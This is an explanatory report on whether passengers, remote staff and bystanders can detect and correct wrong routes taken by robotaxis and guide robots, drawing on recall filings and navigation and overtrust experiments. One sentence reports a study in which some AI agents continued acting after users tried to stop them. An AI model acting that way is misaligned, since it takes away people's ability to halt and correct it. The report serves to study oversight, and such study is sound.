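# Human oversight of autonomous route planning: can passengers and supervisors detect and correct a wrong route?

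## What is a wrong route, and who is there to notice it?

In autonomous route planning, a machine chooses the way from a start to a destination. Driverless taxis do this on public roads. Autonomous wheelchairs and indoor passenger carts (together known as person carrier robots) do it in hospitals and airports, and so do guide robots, which lead a visitor or a blind person through a building on foot. Human oversight of route planning means that somebody watches the result and can change it. That person may be a passenger, a driver who monitors the car, or an employee at a screen many miles away. These machines are no longer rare. The robotaxi company Waymo runs driverless rides in 15 US metropolitan areas (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), and a recall in November 2026 covered 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important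 Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

A route is the sequence of roads, corridors or waypoints from the start to the destination. A trajectory is the exact motion over the next few seconds, chosen to follow the route without collision. A machine can get every trajectory right and still follow a wrong route, as when a car drives safely to the wrong hospital. A route error is a route that leads to the wrong place, through a closed or dangerous place, or nowhere.

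### From the destination to the motor

A trip begins when someone enters a destination in a phone app, on a touchscreen or by voice. A route planner then searches a stored map. The survey *Self-Driving Cars* (2019) sets out the usual formulation, in which the map is a network of waypoints joined by one-way links, and each link has a number attached. The number can measure the time, distance or energy needed to travel the link, or some mixture of these. The planner returns the path with the lowest total.

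Once the vehicle moves, localisation estimates where it is on that map. Engineers often build the map beforehand, while localisation runs live. *Evaluation of Local Planner-Based Stanley Control in Autonomous RC Car Racing Series* (2024), a paper on racing model cars, describes this arrangement. The map may therefore be months old even though the position estimate is current.

*Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) divides the next stage, short-range planning, into two functions. One picks a type of action for the next several seconds (follow the car ahead, yield, overtake), and the other generates the trajectory. Control software then turns the trajectory into steering angles and motor commands.

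Each stage relies on the ones before it. Planning depends on accurate localisation and an up-to-date model of the surroundings (*The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle*, 2026), and a small mistake in one module can spread through all the later ones. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, counts this among the main drawbacks of modular design. The alternative is an end-to-end system, in which a neural network turns sensor data directly into driving commands. It has fewer points where errors can pass between modules, but when it behaves oddly, engineers often cannot trace the cause.

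A route can be wrong even when the search that found it works correctly. Suppose a town has six junctions, A to F, and a car must go from A to F. The roads and their travel times in minutes are A–B 4, B–C 3, C–F 3, A–D 5, D–E 4, E–F 4 and B–E 6. Dijkstra's algorithm, the textbook method for this problem, works outward from A and settles the junctions in order of their shortest travel time from A: B at 4 minutes, D at 5, C at 7, E at 9 and F at 10. The fastest route on the map is A–B–C–F, but a road crew closed B–C last night and nobody has updated the map.

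| Route | Minutes on the outdated map | Minutes on a current map |
|---|---|---|
| A–B–C–F | 10 | no way through |
| A–D–E–F | 13 | 13 |
| A–B–E–F | 14 | 14 |

With a current map, the planner would have sent the car through D and E. With the old one, it sends the car toward the closed road, and the calculation shows no error because 10 minutes is the minimum for the map it had. Marking B–C as slow, at 5 minutes instead of 3, would not have helped, because the route through it would still be the fastest on the map, at 12 minutes. The planner switches only when the listed time for B–C rises above 6 minutes.

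How much the error matters depends on what happens at B. If the car's cameras pick up the barrier, the planner runs again from there, finds B–E–F, and the whole trip takes 14 minutes, one more than the best available. If the software misses the barrier, the car drives into a street with workers in it. This second case is an undetected route error: the system neither stops nor asks for help, since by its own lights it has no problem. (The same arithmetic applies indoors, with corridors and lifts in place of streets.)

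### Kinds of route error

It helps to sort route errors by cause, because the cause decides who could possibly notice.

If the destination is wrong, every later step can work correctly and still lead to the wrong place. For example, a passenger may pick the wrong one of two streets with the same name, or a robot's speech recognition may turn "room 15" into "room 50". The mistake usually just wastes time, but it is more serious for someone on the way to an emergency department, or for a blind person whom a guide robot has left at an unfamiliar exit.

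An endless detour also mostly wastes time. Suppose a robot finds one door blocked and plans a route through another. That door is blocked too, but by then the first blockage is no longer in the robot's memory, so it goes back. Each leg is sensible, but the trip never ends. Milder versions happen on ordinary roads. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) reports interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance software, whose reasons for taking over included "taking the wrong route". One complained that the car would go right and around a square where a simple left turn would do. Another said that the car missed a turn, the navigation recalculated, and the car suddenly swung left across several lanes. The missed turn alone would have wasted about a minute, but the software's attempt to recover from it was dangerous. The study recruited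 its interviewees in Tesla forums and other online communities, and the software was that of 2023 or earlier, so the accounts are evidence that such errors happened but poor evidence of how often.

An outdated map contains a road that no longer exists, or lacks a closure that does, as in the six-junction town. It can cost a minute or a life. In April 2026 Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones planned in advance, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator. Nobody was hurt in the eleven later closed-lane incidents that Rivers counted between October 1 and November 9. (A single closed lane sits on the border between route and trajectory; it belongs here when the right answer was a different road.)

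With a wrong cost, the road exists and is open, but the number the planner uses to compare it with other roads is wrong. This tends to mean a slow trip for a car, but it can be serious for an autonomous wheelchair. If the planner considers distance but not slope, it will choose a short, steep ramp over a long, gentle one, and the chair may tip.

A localisation error spoils a correct route because the vehicle or robot has the wrong position. If a car on a freeway places itself on the service road alongside, it will follow its instructions in the wrong place. A hospital robot's position estimate may be one floor off when it is in a corridor that looks the same as the one below. Near a stairwell, an error of a metre or two is enough to injure someone.

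The hardest case is a legal road that has become dangerous, such as an open, correctly mapped road to the right destination that is under deep water. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that a Waymo car with nobody inside detected possible flood water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and carried on. Comparing the route with the map would not have revealed the danger, so only somebody who looked at the road or the weather could have objected.

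A passenger may not be able to tell at first whether an unexpected turn will avoid a traffic jam, waste five minutes or lead into a construction site.

### Who might notice

Who is there to notice a wrong route depends largely on whether the car needs a driver to watch it. The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5 in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). PAVE's public handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that at Levels 0 to 2 the person is driving, even with their feet off the pedals and without steering. A Level 2 car may steer, brake and accelerate, but the person must still supervise it constantly. From Level 3 upward the system drives, though a Level 3 car may ask the person to take over. Robotaxis are Level 4 cars, which need no human driver within a limited service area. A Level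 5 car would need none anywhere. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* offers the rule of thumb that if you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving.

These levels don't cover route planning, however, because they grade how much of the "dynamic driving task" the machine performs, and that task excludes strategic functions. In its 2020 wording, BSI's *Dynamic driving task (DDT)*, an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, includes steering and emergency braking (milliseconds) and lane choice and overtaking (seconds), but excludes the slower work of scheduling trips and selecting destinations and waypoints. The level therefore specifies who handles the steering and brakes but not who checks where the car is going, so a Level 2 driver can watch the road faultlessly and still follow a wrong route.

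That driver at least has a wheel and pedals. A passenger in a driverless car may have neither, has no duty to watch, and is sometimes asleep. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes one whom Los Angeles firefighters woke by opening the door. A passenger is not a supervisor unless someone has assigned that task, but is often the only person who knows the intended destination.

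*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish the several kinds of remote staff. A remote assistant gives information or advice to a vehicle that continues to drive itself. A remote driver steers and brakes from a distance. Remote monitoring means observing the data a vehicle sends without affecting its motion. SAE's definition of remote assistance, which Shi and colleagues quote, describes it as "event-driven", meaning that help arrives when the system meets a situation it cannot manage. An undetected route error produces no such event, so under that definition the assistant has no reason to check the route. Specialists also disagree on whose job it is to choose another route. Definitions from the industry association 5GAA let remote operators select a new route if needed, while Shi and colleagues leave such strategic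 tasks outside their framework.

A fleet manager coordinates many vehicles at once and probably sees each as a dot on a screen. The manager can't spot a single wrong turn this way but would notice three cars stuck at the same junction, and may be able to have the map changed for all of them.

The last group is bystanders, such as a road worker, a police officer or a nurse in the corridor. They can see a closure or flood directly, but they don't know the destination and have no button for intervening. Potter reported that in November 2026 a California officer swerved in front of a Waymo car to slow it.

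### Four steps to a correction

Anyone correcting a wrong route must notice the deviation, recognise it as an error, have a means to act, and act in time.

The four steps condense what oversight researchers already use. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervention, each with its own preconditions; poor interfaces or information shown too briefly can prevent monitoring before the overseer begins to judge anything. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) asks that overseers have the power to change the outcome, know what to do and when, and be in charge of their own actions. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, models any human task through detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams, and treats failure of the task as failure of one of these. The four steps don't include coordination separately, but it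 becomes necessary as soon as a passenger has to phone someone who can stop the car.

In the six-junction town, the passenger would first have to notice that the car turned toward B when it should have gone toward D. This is hard because the car is following its planned route, so a display that shows the route will show the car exactly on the line. The passenger must then conclude that the turn is a mistake and not a shortcut, and must have a stop button or a person who answers. All of this must happen before the car reaches the barrier. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres a second, so a barrier that comes into view 100 metres ahead leaves roughly seven seconds.

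Oversight has also failed at the later steps with software agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts failures between people and these agents. It assigns 60 of 695 cases to "no timely intervention", where users saw that something was wrong but could not prevent the immediate consequence. It assigns another 42 to failed intervention or handoff, and in 17 of those the agent continued after the user tried to stop it. A collection of failures cannot give a success rate, and findings about software agents may not apply to cars. But these cases show that people can complete the first two steps and still fail at a later one.

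In a hypothetical case, a passenger has an 80% chance of noticing, a 70% chance of then recognising the error, an 80% chance of having a working means to act, and a 70% chance of using it in time. Each step is fairly likely to succeed, but the chance that all four do is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 31%.

The multiplication is exact only if each figure is conditional on having passed the earlier steps. Averages over all passengers will mislead, because the steps are not independent. Suppose half the passengers know the area, and notice and recognise errors with probability 0.9 each, while the other half are visitors with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. The averages are 0.7 and 0.6, which multiply to 42%, but the true share who get through both steps is 48%, because passengers who know the area are more likely to pass each one. Dependence can also make the true share lower than the product.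 For example, a passenger who waits another kilometre to be sure is more likely to be right but less likely to be in time. A single cause, such as sleep, can also make every step fail at once.

The same caution applies to adding a second watcher. If a passenger and a remote employee each had a 31% chance of correcting an error, and their failures were independent, at least one would succeed about 52% of the time. But if both screens show the same outdated map, with B–C still open on it, the two people will tend to miss the same errors, and the second watcher will add much less than this calculation suggests.

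## Can a passenger tell that the vehicle has gone the wrong way?

To notice a wrong turn, a passenger has to compare the view from the window with something they already know. Psychologists divide that knowledge into several kinds. Landmark knowledge is the ability to recognise particular places, such as the church near the office. Route knowledge is a series of places with an action at each, such as turning right at the church and left at the school. Survey knowledge resembles a map, with distances and directions, and lets a person point toward home from a street they have never visited. Chrastil and Warren (2015), in *Active and Passive Spatial Learning in Human Navigation*, add graph knowledge, which is knowing how places connect without necessarily knowing how far apart they are.

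Suppose a car in the six-junction town is travelling from A to F and turns toward B because its outdated map doesn't show that a road ahead is closed. A passenger who knows only the route through D and E will immediately think the turn is wrong, but would think the same of any legitimate detour. A passenger with graph knowledge knows that B also leads to F, and will probably see nothing wrong as the car continues toward the closed road. Survey knowledge doesn't help here either, because the car is heading in roughly the right direction. It would help if the passenger had picked the wrong one of two streets with the same name, since the car might then set off in the opposite direction. When the fault is an outdated map, a passenger who knows the town well may therefore be less likely to object than one who knows a single route. A visitor with none of this knowledge can only follow the trip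 on a phone or wonder why it is taking so long.

### What passengers learn on the way

Regular passengers could in principle learn a route by riding it. Most experiments on this compare what people remember of a place after exploring it with what others remember after only seeing it go by. None of the experiments described here took passengers the wrong way to see whether they would object, so their evidence is indirect. They are still relevant because passengers who remember little of the usual route have little to compare a wrong one with.

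Sandamas and Foreman (2015), in *Active Versus Passive Acquisition of Spatial Knowledge While Controlling a Vehicle*, describe a study from about 1970 in which hundreds of people in a growing Venezuelan city drew maps of it. Those who drove drew better maps than those who mostly took buses or taxis. But drivers differ from passengers in several ways. They steer, usually choose the route and have to read the signs, and people with a good sense of direction may be keener to drive.

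Chrastil and Warren tried to separate some of these. They gave 96 people ten minutes to learn where eight objects were in a virtual hedge maze. Some walked through the maze wearing a headset, while others sat and watched it move past. Within each group, some people chose their own path and the rest followed another participant's. If they were walking, an experimenter led them by the arm, and if they were seated, they watched a replay. Everyone then had to walk from one object to another 40 times, with about 30 seconds for each attempt and sometimes a barrier across the shortest path.

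Among the first 64 participants, walkers who had chosen their own way ended at the right object on 61% of attempts, compared with 46% for walkers the experimenter had led. Seated participants were right on 48% of attempts if they had chosen the way and 38% if they had only watched. Guessing among the eight objects would have given 12.5%. The seated watchers, who are the most like car passengers, learned a fair amount, though less than the other groups.

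The advantage of choosing is less certain than these percentages make it appear. It was not statistically significant with 64 people (p = 0.10), but it passed the usual 5% threshold after the researchers added 32 more walkers (p = 0.044). They acknowledge that adding participants after looking at the data can affect the risk of a false positive. Among the seated participants alone, choosing made no significant difference. The effect was clearest when a barrier forced walkers to find another way round. This result matters most for passengers, who need to judge whether an unexpected turn still leads to the destination.

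By contrast, Chrastil and Warren (2013) found in an earlier experiment that choosing the way made no difference to survey knowledge, but the bodily information from walking (the commands to the legs and the sensations that come back from them) did. The sense of balance, which a car passenger does have, contributed nothing measurable. A passenger neither walks nor chooses, and so lacks the main source of both kinds of knowledge. These results may not apply to a city, however, because a city is much larger than the 11-by-12-metre maze and people need more than ten minutes to learn its layout.

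Choosing the route may matter more than steering for learning an environment. In *Comparing decision-making and control for learning a virtual environment* (Bakdash, Linkenauger and Proffitt, 2008), people who decided where to go in a virtual city without steering learned it about as well as people who did both, while people who only steered learned much less. Von Stülpnagel's dissertation, *The influence of active and passive navigation on spatial memory of drivers* (2011), started from the same idea, that a co-driver who navigates need not learn less than a driver who follows instructions. Three of its six experiments used tandem bicycles in a park, with one person steering and the other sitting behind. Some pairs had to work out the way from map segments that showed only a start and a destination, and others got segments with the best course already drawn in. According to Sandamas and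 Foreman's summary of the published tandem work, steering helped people recognise landmarks, but working out the way gave them better route and survey knowledge.

In Sandamas and Foreman's own experiment, people explored a virtual town for ten minutes with a steering wheel and pedals, looking for four locations, and the next participant watched a recording of each drive. The drivers both steered and chose the route, so on either theory they should have learned more than the watchers. But across all 34 participants, the drivers were no better at pointing to places out of sight, marking them on a map or finding the shortest way between them. Sandamas and Foreman favour the explanation that working the controls takes up attention that would otherwise go to the surroundings. In their earlier studies, watchers were better than explorers at placing locations on a map until the researchers gave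 the explorers practice with the controls.

The average also hides a difference between people who drove in everyday life and those who didn't. Drivers marked the locations more accurately in either role, and they found routes better after steering than after watching. Non-drivers did not benefit from steering. Splitting 34 people four ways leaves very small groups, so this is weak evidence at most, but it fits the idea that steering interferes with learning only while it still takes a lot of effort. Taken together, the experiments suggest that choosing the route is what helps, though the effect is modest and depends on the procedure. If that is right, drivers who obey a navigation system already lose much of the learning benefit that a robotaxi passenger loses.

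### Learning a route from an autopilot

In *To Drive or to Be Driven*, Brishtel, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) compared how well people remember a route after an autopilot drives it and after they drive it themselves. Twenty employees of a German research centre learned three routes through a virtual town in a driving simulator. An autopilot drove them along one route. They drove another themselves, following a line that a navigation system projected onto the road. They drove the third with a printed map, which they could study beforehand for as long as they liked. After each route, they had to drive it again from memory. They also rated the effort of each drive on a standard questionnaire, on which a higher score means more effort.

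| How they learned the route | Average wrong turns from memory | Effort while learning | Effort from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 1.35 | 42 | 53 |
| Navigation system | 1.50 | 45 | 54 |
| Printed map | 0.35 | 55 | 45 |

Wrong turns were about equally common with the autopilot and the navigation system, as one would expect if steering adds little once a machine has chosen the way. But only the difference between the printed map and the navigation system was statistically significant. The difference between the map and the autopilot was nearly as large, but a few people made many wrong turns while most made few, and with 20 participants chance could have produced it. People who had nothing to do but look out of the window remembered no more landmarks than the others, although Brishtel and colleagues had expected them to remember more.

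Real passengers probably learn less about their route than these participants did. The test routes took about three and a half minutes and had no traffic or pedestrians, so a real passenger has more to look at and more to forget. The participants also knew that they would have to repeat the drive. *How does navigation system behavior influence human behavior?* reports that people who know they must learn a route learn it better than people who don't, and hardly any robotaxi passengers intend to memorise theirs.

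Map users may have done better partly because they saw the whole route before they set off. If so, studying a map for a minute before the ride could help a passenger more than looking out of the window during it. This is a guess, because nobody in the experiment studied a map and then let the autopilot drive.

There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. Brishtel and colleagues describe an online survey of 204 people in which frequent passengers reported more trouble finding their way and were more likely to get lost near home. The survey used ordinary car passengers as a stand-in for users of autonomous vehicles, though a later summary by Schade (2026) in *RideGuide* wrongly describes them as frequent users of such vehicles. The answers were self-reported, and people who get lost easily may prefer to let somebody else drive.

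In Schade's own study, one of the newest on robotaxis, twelve people watched a ten-minute recording of a ride through Zurich, filmed from the back seat, while a conversational guide answered their questions about the surroundings. Afterwards they could name 3.3 landmarks on average. All twelve had the guide, so we can't tell whether it helped. A passenger may also remember the name of a church without knowing which way the car should turn there.

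### Passengers who are not watching

All these participants were awake and facing forward. Austin recorded 99 emergency calls about sleeping passengers in Waymo's first nine months there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026). San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025, according to officials in Austin; San Francisco's own officials would not give a figure. About 3% of the Austin calls ended with a trip to hospital, so nearly all the passengers were just asleep or drunk. The man whom firefighters woke in Los Angeles had booked a six-minute trip that had ended almost an hour earlier. A remote employee had repeatedly tried to wake him through the car's speakers.

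These figures do not measure what share of passengers sleep, and robotaxi companies do not publish it. Nobody makes an emergency call about a passenger who nods off for five minutes and wakes at the kerb, so the number of sleepers must be higher than the number of calls, perhaps much higher. This matters because a passenger who sleeps through a wrong turn may also sleep through the arrival.

Many others are awake but busy. Schade cites research predicting that passengers will spend the ride on work, entertainment or rest. Someone who reads messages for most of a trip and looks up at an unfamiliar junction can't tell whether the car took a wrong turn or made several correct turns while they weren't looking.

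Some passengers could pay attention and still not notice a wrong route. Minors already ride in driverless cars; Neuman (2026) describes two 15-year-old riders in *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*. A teenager may know the neighbourhood well, but a seven-year-old may recognise the school gate and not the way there. A person with dementia may forget the destination halfway or feel lost on a correct route, so neither silence nor protest reliably indicates whether the route is right. Blind passengers can count turns, keep track of the time and listen to directions on a phone, but they cannot use a route display on a screen.

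Average detection rates for attentive people therefore overstate how many passengers overall would notice a wrong turn. If 80% of attentive passengers would notice a certain wrong turn, but 30% of all passengers are asleep or absorbed in something else, 56% of all passengers would notice it.

### The flight to Edinburgh

On 25 March 2019 a British Airways flight from London City Airport to Düsseldorf landed in Edinburgh. WDL Aviation, the German company operating the flight for the airline, had filed the wrong flight plan, and no automated route planner was at fault. Someone at WDL had apparently repeated the previous day's plan, British Airways told the BBC, whose report RNZ carried as *Flight lands in Edinburgh instead of Dusseldorf by mistake* (2019). The case is useful here because the passengers were adults who had all chosen the same destination, and some knew the trip well.

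*British Airways flight to Germany lands in Scotland* (Coffey, 2019) reported that the plane took off at 7.46 and landed at 8.47. It was due in Düsseldorf at 9.40 local time, which is 8.40 in Britain, so the length of the flight gave the passengers no clue. One of them told CNN (Dixon and Mezzofiore, 2019) that most passengers slept or worked during the flight and realised where they were only during the descent. In other accounts, passengers found out from the "welcome to Edinburgh" announcement. One passenger, who flew to Düsseldorf every week for work, said that everybody thought the pilot's announcement was a joke. Another saw mountains where she expected the industrial landscape of western Germany, so knowing the landmarks helped her detect the error, but far too late to change where the plane landed.

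Her boyfriend in London had better information than anyone in the cabin because he was following the flight on a tracking website. He saw it heading north but assumed "a system error of some sort" until she wrote that they were in Edinburgh. The crew and air traffic control saw nothing wrong because the plane was following the flight plan they had.

A car passenger has some advantages over these people, since streets have names and more is visible from the ground than from above the clouds. But the flight lasted an hour, and many robotaxi trips take only a few minutes. The case is fairly good evidence that knowing the destination doesn't lead people to check the direction of travel, at least when they have no reason to expect trouble.

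### Why an unexpected turn is weak evidence

The boyfriend's conclusion was wrong but sensible, since tracking websites probably go wrong more often than airliners fly to the wrong country. A passenger in a driverless car has the same problem, because most surprising turns have a good explanation, such as traffic, roadworks or a one-way street.

Suppose that out of 1,000 rides, 1 has a route error and 100 have a legitimate detour that surprises the passenger. Only 1 in 101 of these deviations is an error. If passengers object to 80% of errors and 20% of legitimate detours, they will make an average of 0.8 correct objections and 20 mistaken ones, so about 4% of their objections (0.8 ÷ 20.8) will be right.

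The figures are invented, but varying them shows which ones matter.

| Share of errors that passengers object to | Share of detours that passengers object to | Correct objections per 1,000 rides | Mistaken objections per 1,000 rides | Share of objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.8 | 20 | 4% |
| 100% | 20% | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| 80% | 5% | 0.8 | 5 | 14% |
| 80% | 1% | 0.8 | 1 | 44% |

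Perfect vigilance barely helps because there is only one error to find. Telling detours from errors helps a great deal, but it requires graph knowledge and up-to-date information about the roads, and passengers have little of either. The calculation also assumes that nobody objects during the other 899 rides. If 1% of those passengers did, there would be about nine more mistaken objections, and the first figure would fall below 3%. More frequent errors would raise it. With 10 errors in every 1,000 rides, the same passengers would be right about 29% of the time.

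A company that learns that 24 out of 25 complaints are mistaken will be tempted to ignore them, and passengers who have been wrong a few times may stop complaining. But in the first case, an objection still raises the chance of an error from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 26. That is too low to justify stopping a car on a busy road, but high enough to justify spending half a minute checking the destination and the closures ahead. Silence is only partly reassuring, because passengers in this example don't object to one error in five.

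Passengers can judge whether the destination is wrong more reliably than whether a turn is wrong. If a passenger thinks the car should have turned left at the lights, there could be many valid reasons for going straight on. There are few innocent explanations for heading to the wrong hospital, and the passenger usually has better information than the software about which hospital is right. When a flight to Düsseldorf landed in Edinburgh by mistake, the pilot asked everyone who wanted to go to Düsseldorf to raise a hand, and all the passengers did.

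## Do people follow a navigation system or robot that is leading them wrong?

A passenger who stays silent on a wrong route may have missed the error, or may have noticed it and gone along with it. Since the 1990s, researchers have given people bad directions to see how they respond. The participants chose roads in a driving simulator or followed a robot on foot, so none of them were passengers in a car that was driving itself the wrong way. The experiments still show how people treat a guide they have reason to doubt.

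Researchers often describe the problem as overtrust, defined in Communications of the ACM as underestimating how likely a robot is to fail, how bad the failure would be, or both. Following a wrong direction does not prove overtrust, because someone may know that a guide is wrong a quarter of the time and still do better with it than alone.

### Drivers with unreliable traffic reports

Kantowitz, Hanowski and Kantowitz (1997), in *Driver Acceptance of Unreliable Traffic Information in Familiar and Unfamiliar Settings*, asked how accurate traffic information must be before drivers will use it. They had 48 people who knew Seattle make two simulated trips across Seattle and two across an invented "New City". New City used Seattle's road network, rotated 90 degrees on the map, and video of streets from elsewhere in the region, so it was unfamiliar to the drivers but had the same layout.

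The fullest account is the Federal Highway Administration's *Development of Human Factors Guidelines for Advanced Traveler Information Systems* (1998). Each trip had seven stretches of road, and before driving along one, the driver had to ask the system whether traffic there was light or heavy. Drivers started each trip with a $15 bonus and lost a little of it for every slow choice, and half of what was left whenever they ran into heavy traffic. On the first two trips, every report was correct. On the last two, the system was wrong about two of the seven stretches for some drivers (71% accuracy) and about four of the seven for the others (43%).

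Drivers kept using the information when it was 71% accurate. Their trust fell after a false report and rose again after true ones, though not always fully. At 43% accuracy, their average trust in the system dropped below their confidence in their own judgement. The researchers recommended that designers keep accuracy above 71%, but they tested nothing between the two levels, so the point at which drivers stop using the information could be anywhere between 43% and 71%. The false reports also always came after two faultless trips, so a system that makes mistakes on its first day might lose its users sooner.

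Wrong reports also made drivers ask for information more often, about 35 times per trip compared with 27. This is a reasonable response to doubt, but their only source was the same system that had given the wrong reports.

Drivers lost more money in Seattle, the city they knew, than in New City. Even when every report was true, they lost an average of $10.34 per trip in Seattle and $8.67 in New City. They asked for about as much information in both places, so they seem to have given it less weight in Seattle. Schaub, Hipp and colleagues (2012), in *On Credibility Improvements for Automotive Navigation Systems*, distinguish gullibility errors, in which a driver acts on a wrong command that seems credible, from incredulity errors, in which a driver rejects a correct one. Drivers in Seattle apparently made more incredulity errors, and there is no sign that they made fewer gullibility errors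 to compensate, since they also lost more on the trips with false reports. Part of the difference may come from the simulation, because the video clips determined the traffic and a driver who knew which roads were usually clear could easily have guessed wrong.

Earlier simulator studies had conflicting results on whether familiarity with the roads affects how much navigation advice drivers accept. According to the Federal Highway Administration report, Bonsall and Parry found that drivers accepted less advice as they learned an artificial road network, while Allen and colleagues found no effect of familiarity in a real one. The two teams meant different things by familiarity, since someone who learns an artificial network through a navigation system also learns the system's faults.

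One explanation, from research on industrial control, is that people leave a task to a machine when they trust it more than themselves. De Vries, Midden and Bouwhuis applied this idea to route planning in 2003, when they studied how errors affect people's choice between automatic and manual planning. The explanation fits the Seattle results fairly well. Drivers had more self-confidence in the city they knew, and it exceeded their trust in the system only there.

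Using a poor guide can still be better than having none. Ma and Kaber had 20 people drive through a simulated suburb with directions from either a person on a mobile phone or an automated display. The directions were 100%, 80% or 60% accurate. Participants expected more of the machine at the start, and their trust in both guides fell as the directions got worse. They also made more driving errors with worse directions, but they made the most in a control condition in which they got no directions and answered a telemarketing survey instead. (The survey was probably a distraction in itself, so the comparison is not quite fair to people who find their own way.)

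All these drivers could find out whether the advice was good by following it, but a passenger who reaches the right destination by a poor route may never learn that there was a better one. In *Assessing technology in the absence of proof*, de Vries, van den Berg and Midden (2015) ran three experiments with a route planner whose users could not check the outcome, and measured trust partly by how many credits people staked on it. Other people's opinions of the planner had some influence, but seeing it behave consistently had more. Users also trusted it more if what they saw looked plausible. People may therefore trust a wrong route based on an outdated map, since such a route can be both consistent and plausible. In the six-junction town, the planner will propose the route through B and C every time, and that route looks sensible.

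### The robot in the smoke

The best-known experiment on whether people follow a guide that is leading them wrong took place in an office building. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and four colleagues, reports the main result, and Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how the team staged the experiment.

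The researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, without telling them the purpose of the study. A brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which a hidden researcher controlled, led each volunteer to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. The robot guided some volunteers competently, but with others it went into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the conference room.

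While the volunteers were reading with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. Anyone who opened the door saw the smoke and the robot, which was now lit up in red and pointing with white arms toward an exit at the back of the building. The volunteers had come in by a different doorway, which had exit signs.

All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier. The researchers had expected those 13 not to follow it. The experiment shows that a large majority will follow such a robot, but the sample is too small to show that everybody will. If one in five people would refuse, a group of 13 would still all follow it about 1 time in 18 (0.8^13 ≈ 0.055).

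The other 16 volunteers took part in follow-up conditions with more blatant failures. In one, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter told the volunteer that it had broken down. In another, the robot made its mistake during the emergency, pointing to a dark room with no visible exit and furniture in the way. People questioned the robot's directions only when it made an obvious error like this during the emergency, and some followed them even then.

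Across all the conditions, 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left through the marked exit, according to R&D World. Everyone in the main experiment followed the robot, so the five exceptions must have been among the 16 people in the follow-ups. The paper reports that most people in the dark-room condition did not leave by the safe way they had come in. That majority would include anyone who waited beside the robot, so the result does not show that most people walked into the dark room.

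The main experiment has another weakness as evidence about wrong routes, which is that the robot pointed to a real exit, away from the smoke in the hallway the volunteers had come through. A sensible person with no robot might have gone the same way. The fact that all 26 volunteers followed the robot is therefore good evidence that people will give a guide another chance after it has got lost, but weaker evidence that they will follow it into a mistake. The dark room trial tested whether they would do that, but with far fewer people.

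### Trust, politeness or a safe experiment

Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, thought that people assume robots know more about the world than they really do. The team also suggested that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) add in *The Development of Overtrust* that people in danger may be glad to share responsibility, so that someone else is to blame if things go badly. The volunteers may also have reasoned that a robot with "Emergency Guide" on its side would know the fire exits, even if it had trouble finding conference rooms.

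These explanations assume the volunteers believed the emergency was real, but the volunteers knew they were in a study. They had agreed to follow a robot, and they may have thought it rude to stop, or assumed that a university would not let them come to harm. A wish to please the experimenter doesn't easily explain why people followed a robot that the experimenter had just called broken. It is harder to rule out that they followed it because they believed nothing bad could happen. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, warns that researchers cannot assume people will react in a real emergency as they do in the laboratory.

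Two online experiments with virtual mazes provide more direct evidence about motives. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) had people look for the exit in two different mazes and choose beforehand whether to use a robot guide. The robot either led them straight to the exit or performed badly, taking a roundabout route or stopping in a corner with no exit in sight. In the first experiment, 106 people could earn a dollar for getting out within 30 seconds, and the bonus shrank to nothing over the next minute. In the second, 129 people had 60 seconds to "survive" an emergency.

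| Maze | Chose the robot at first | Chose it again after good guidance | Chose it again after bad guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bonus | 85% | 83% | 70% |
| Simulated emergency | 70% | 97% | about 50% |

The last two columns leave out anyone who refused the robot the first time, so they describe people who were already willing to rely on it. In the bonus maze, bad guidance made little difference to whether they used the robot again, and the gap between 83% and 70% was not statistically significant. Of the 60 people who had a bad robot, 42 used it the second time but only 24 said they trusted it, so at least 18 followed it without saying they trusted it.

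Using the robot again after it has failed once can be reasonable. The researchers told participants that people typically earned about $1.00 with a good robot, nothing with a bad one, and $0.50 on their own. If *p* is the chance that the robot will guide well next time, using it earns *p* dollars on average, which beats going alone whenever *p* is above one half. Someone who blames the first failure on bad luck might well believe that it is. They would be wrong, because the robot always behaved the same way in the second maze as in the first, but nobody had told them that.

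The odds in the emergency maze were similar, since participants were told that about half of people survived without help. Yet they were quicker to abandon a bad robot, so even an imaginary threat seems to have made them more careful. The threat may not be the whole explanation, because the robot also looked different, with arms and an evacuation sign, and the time limit was stricter.

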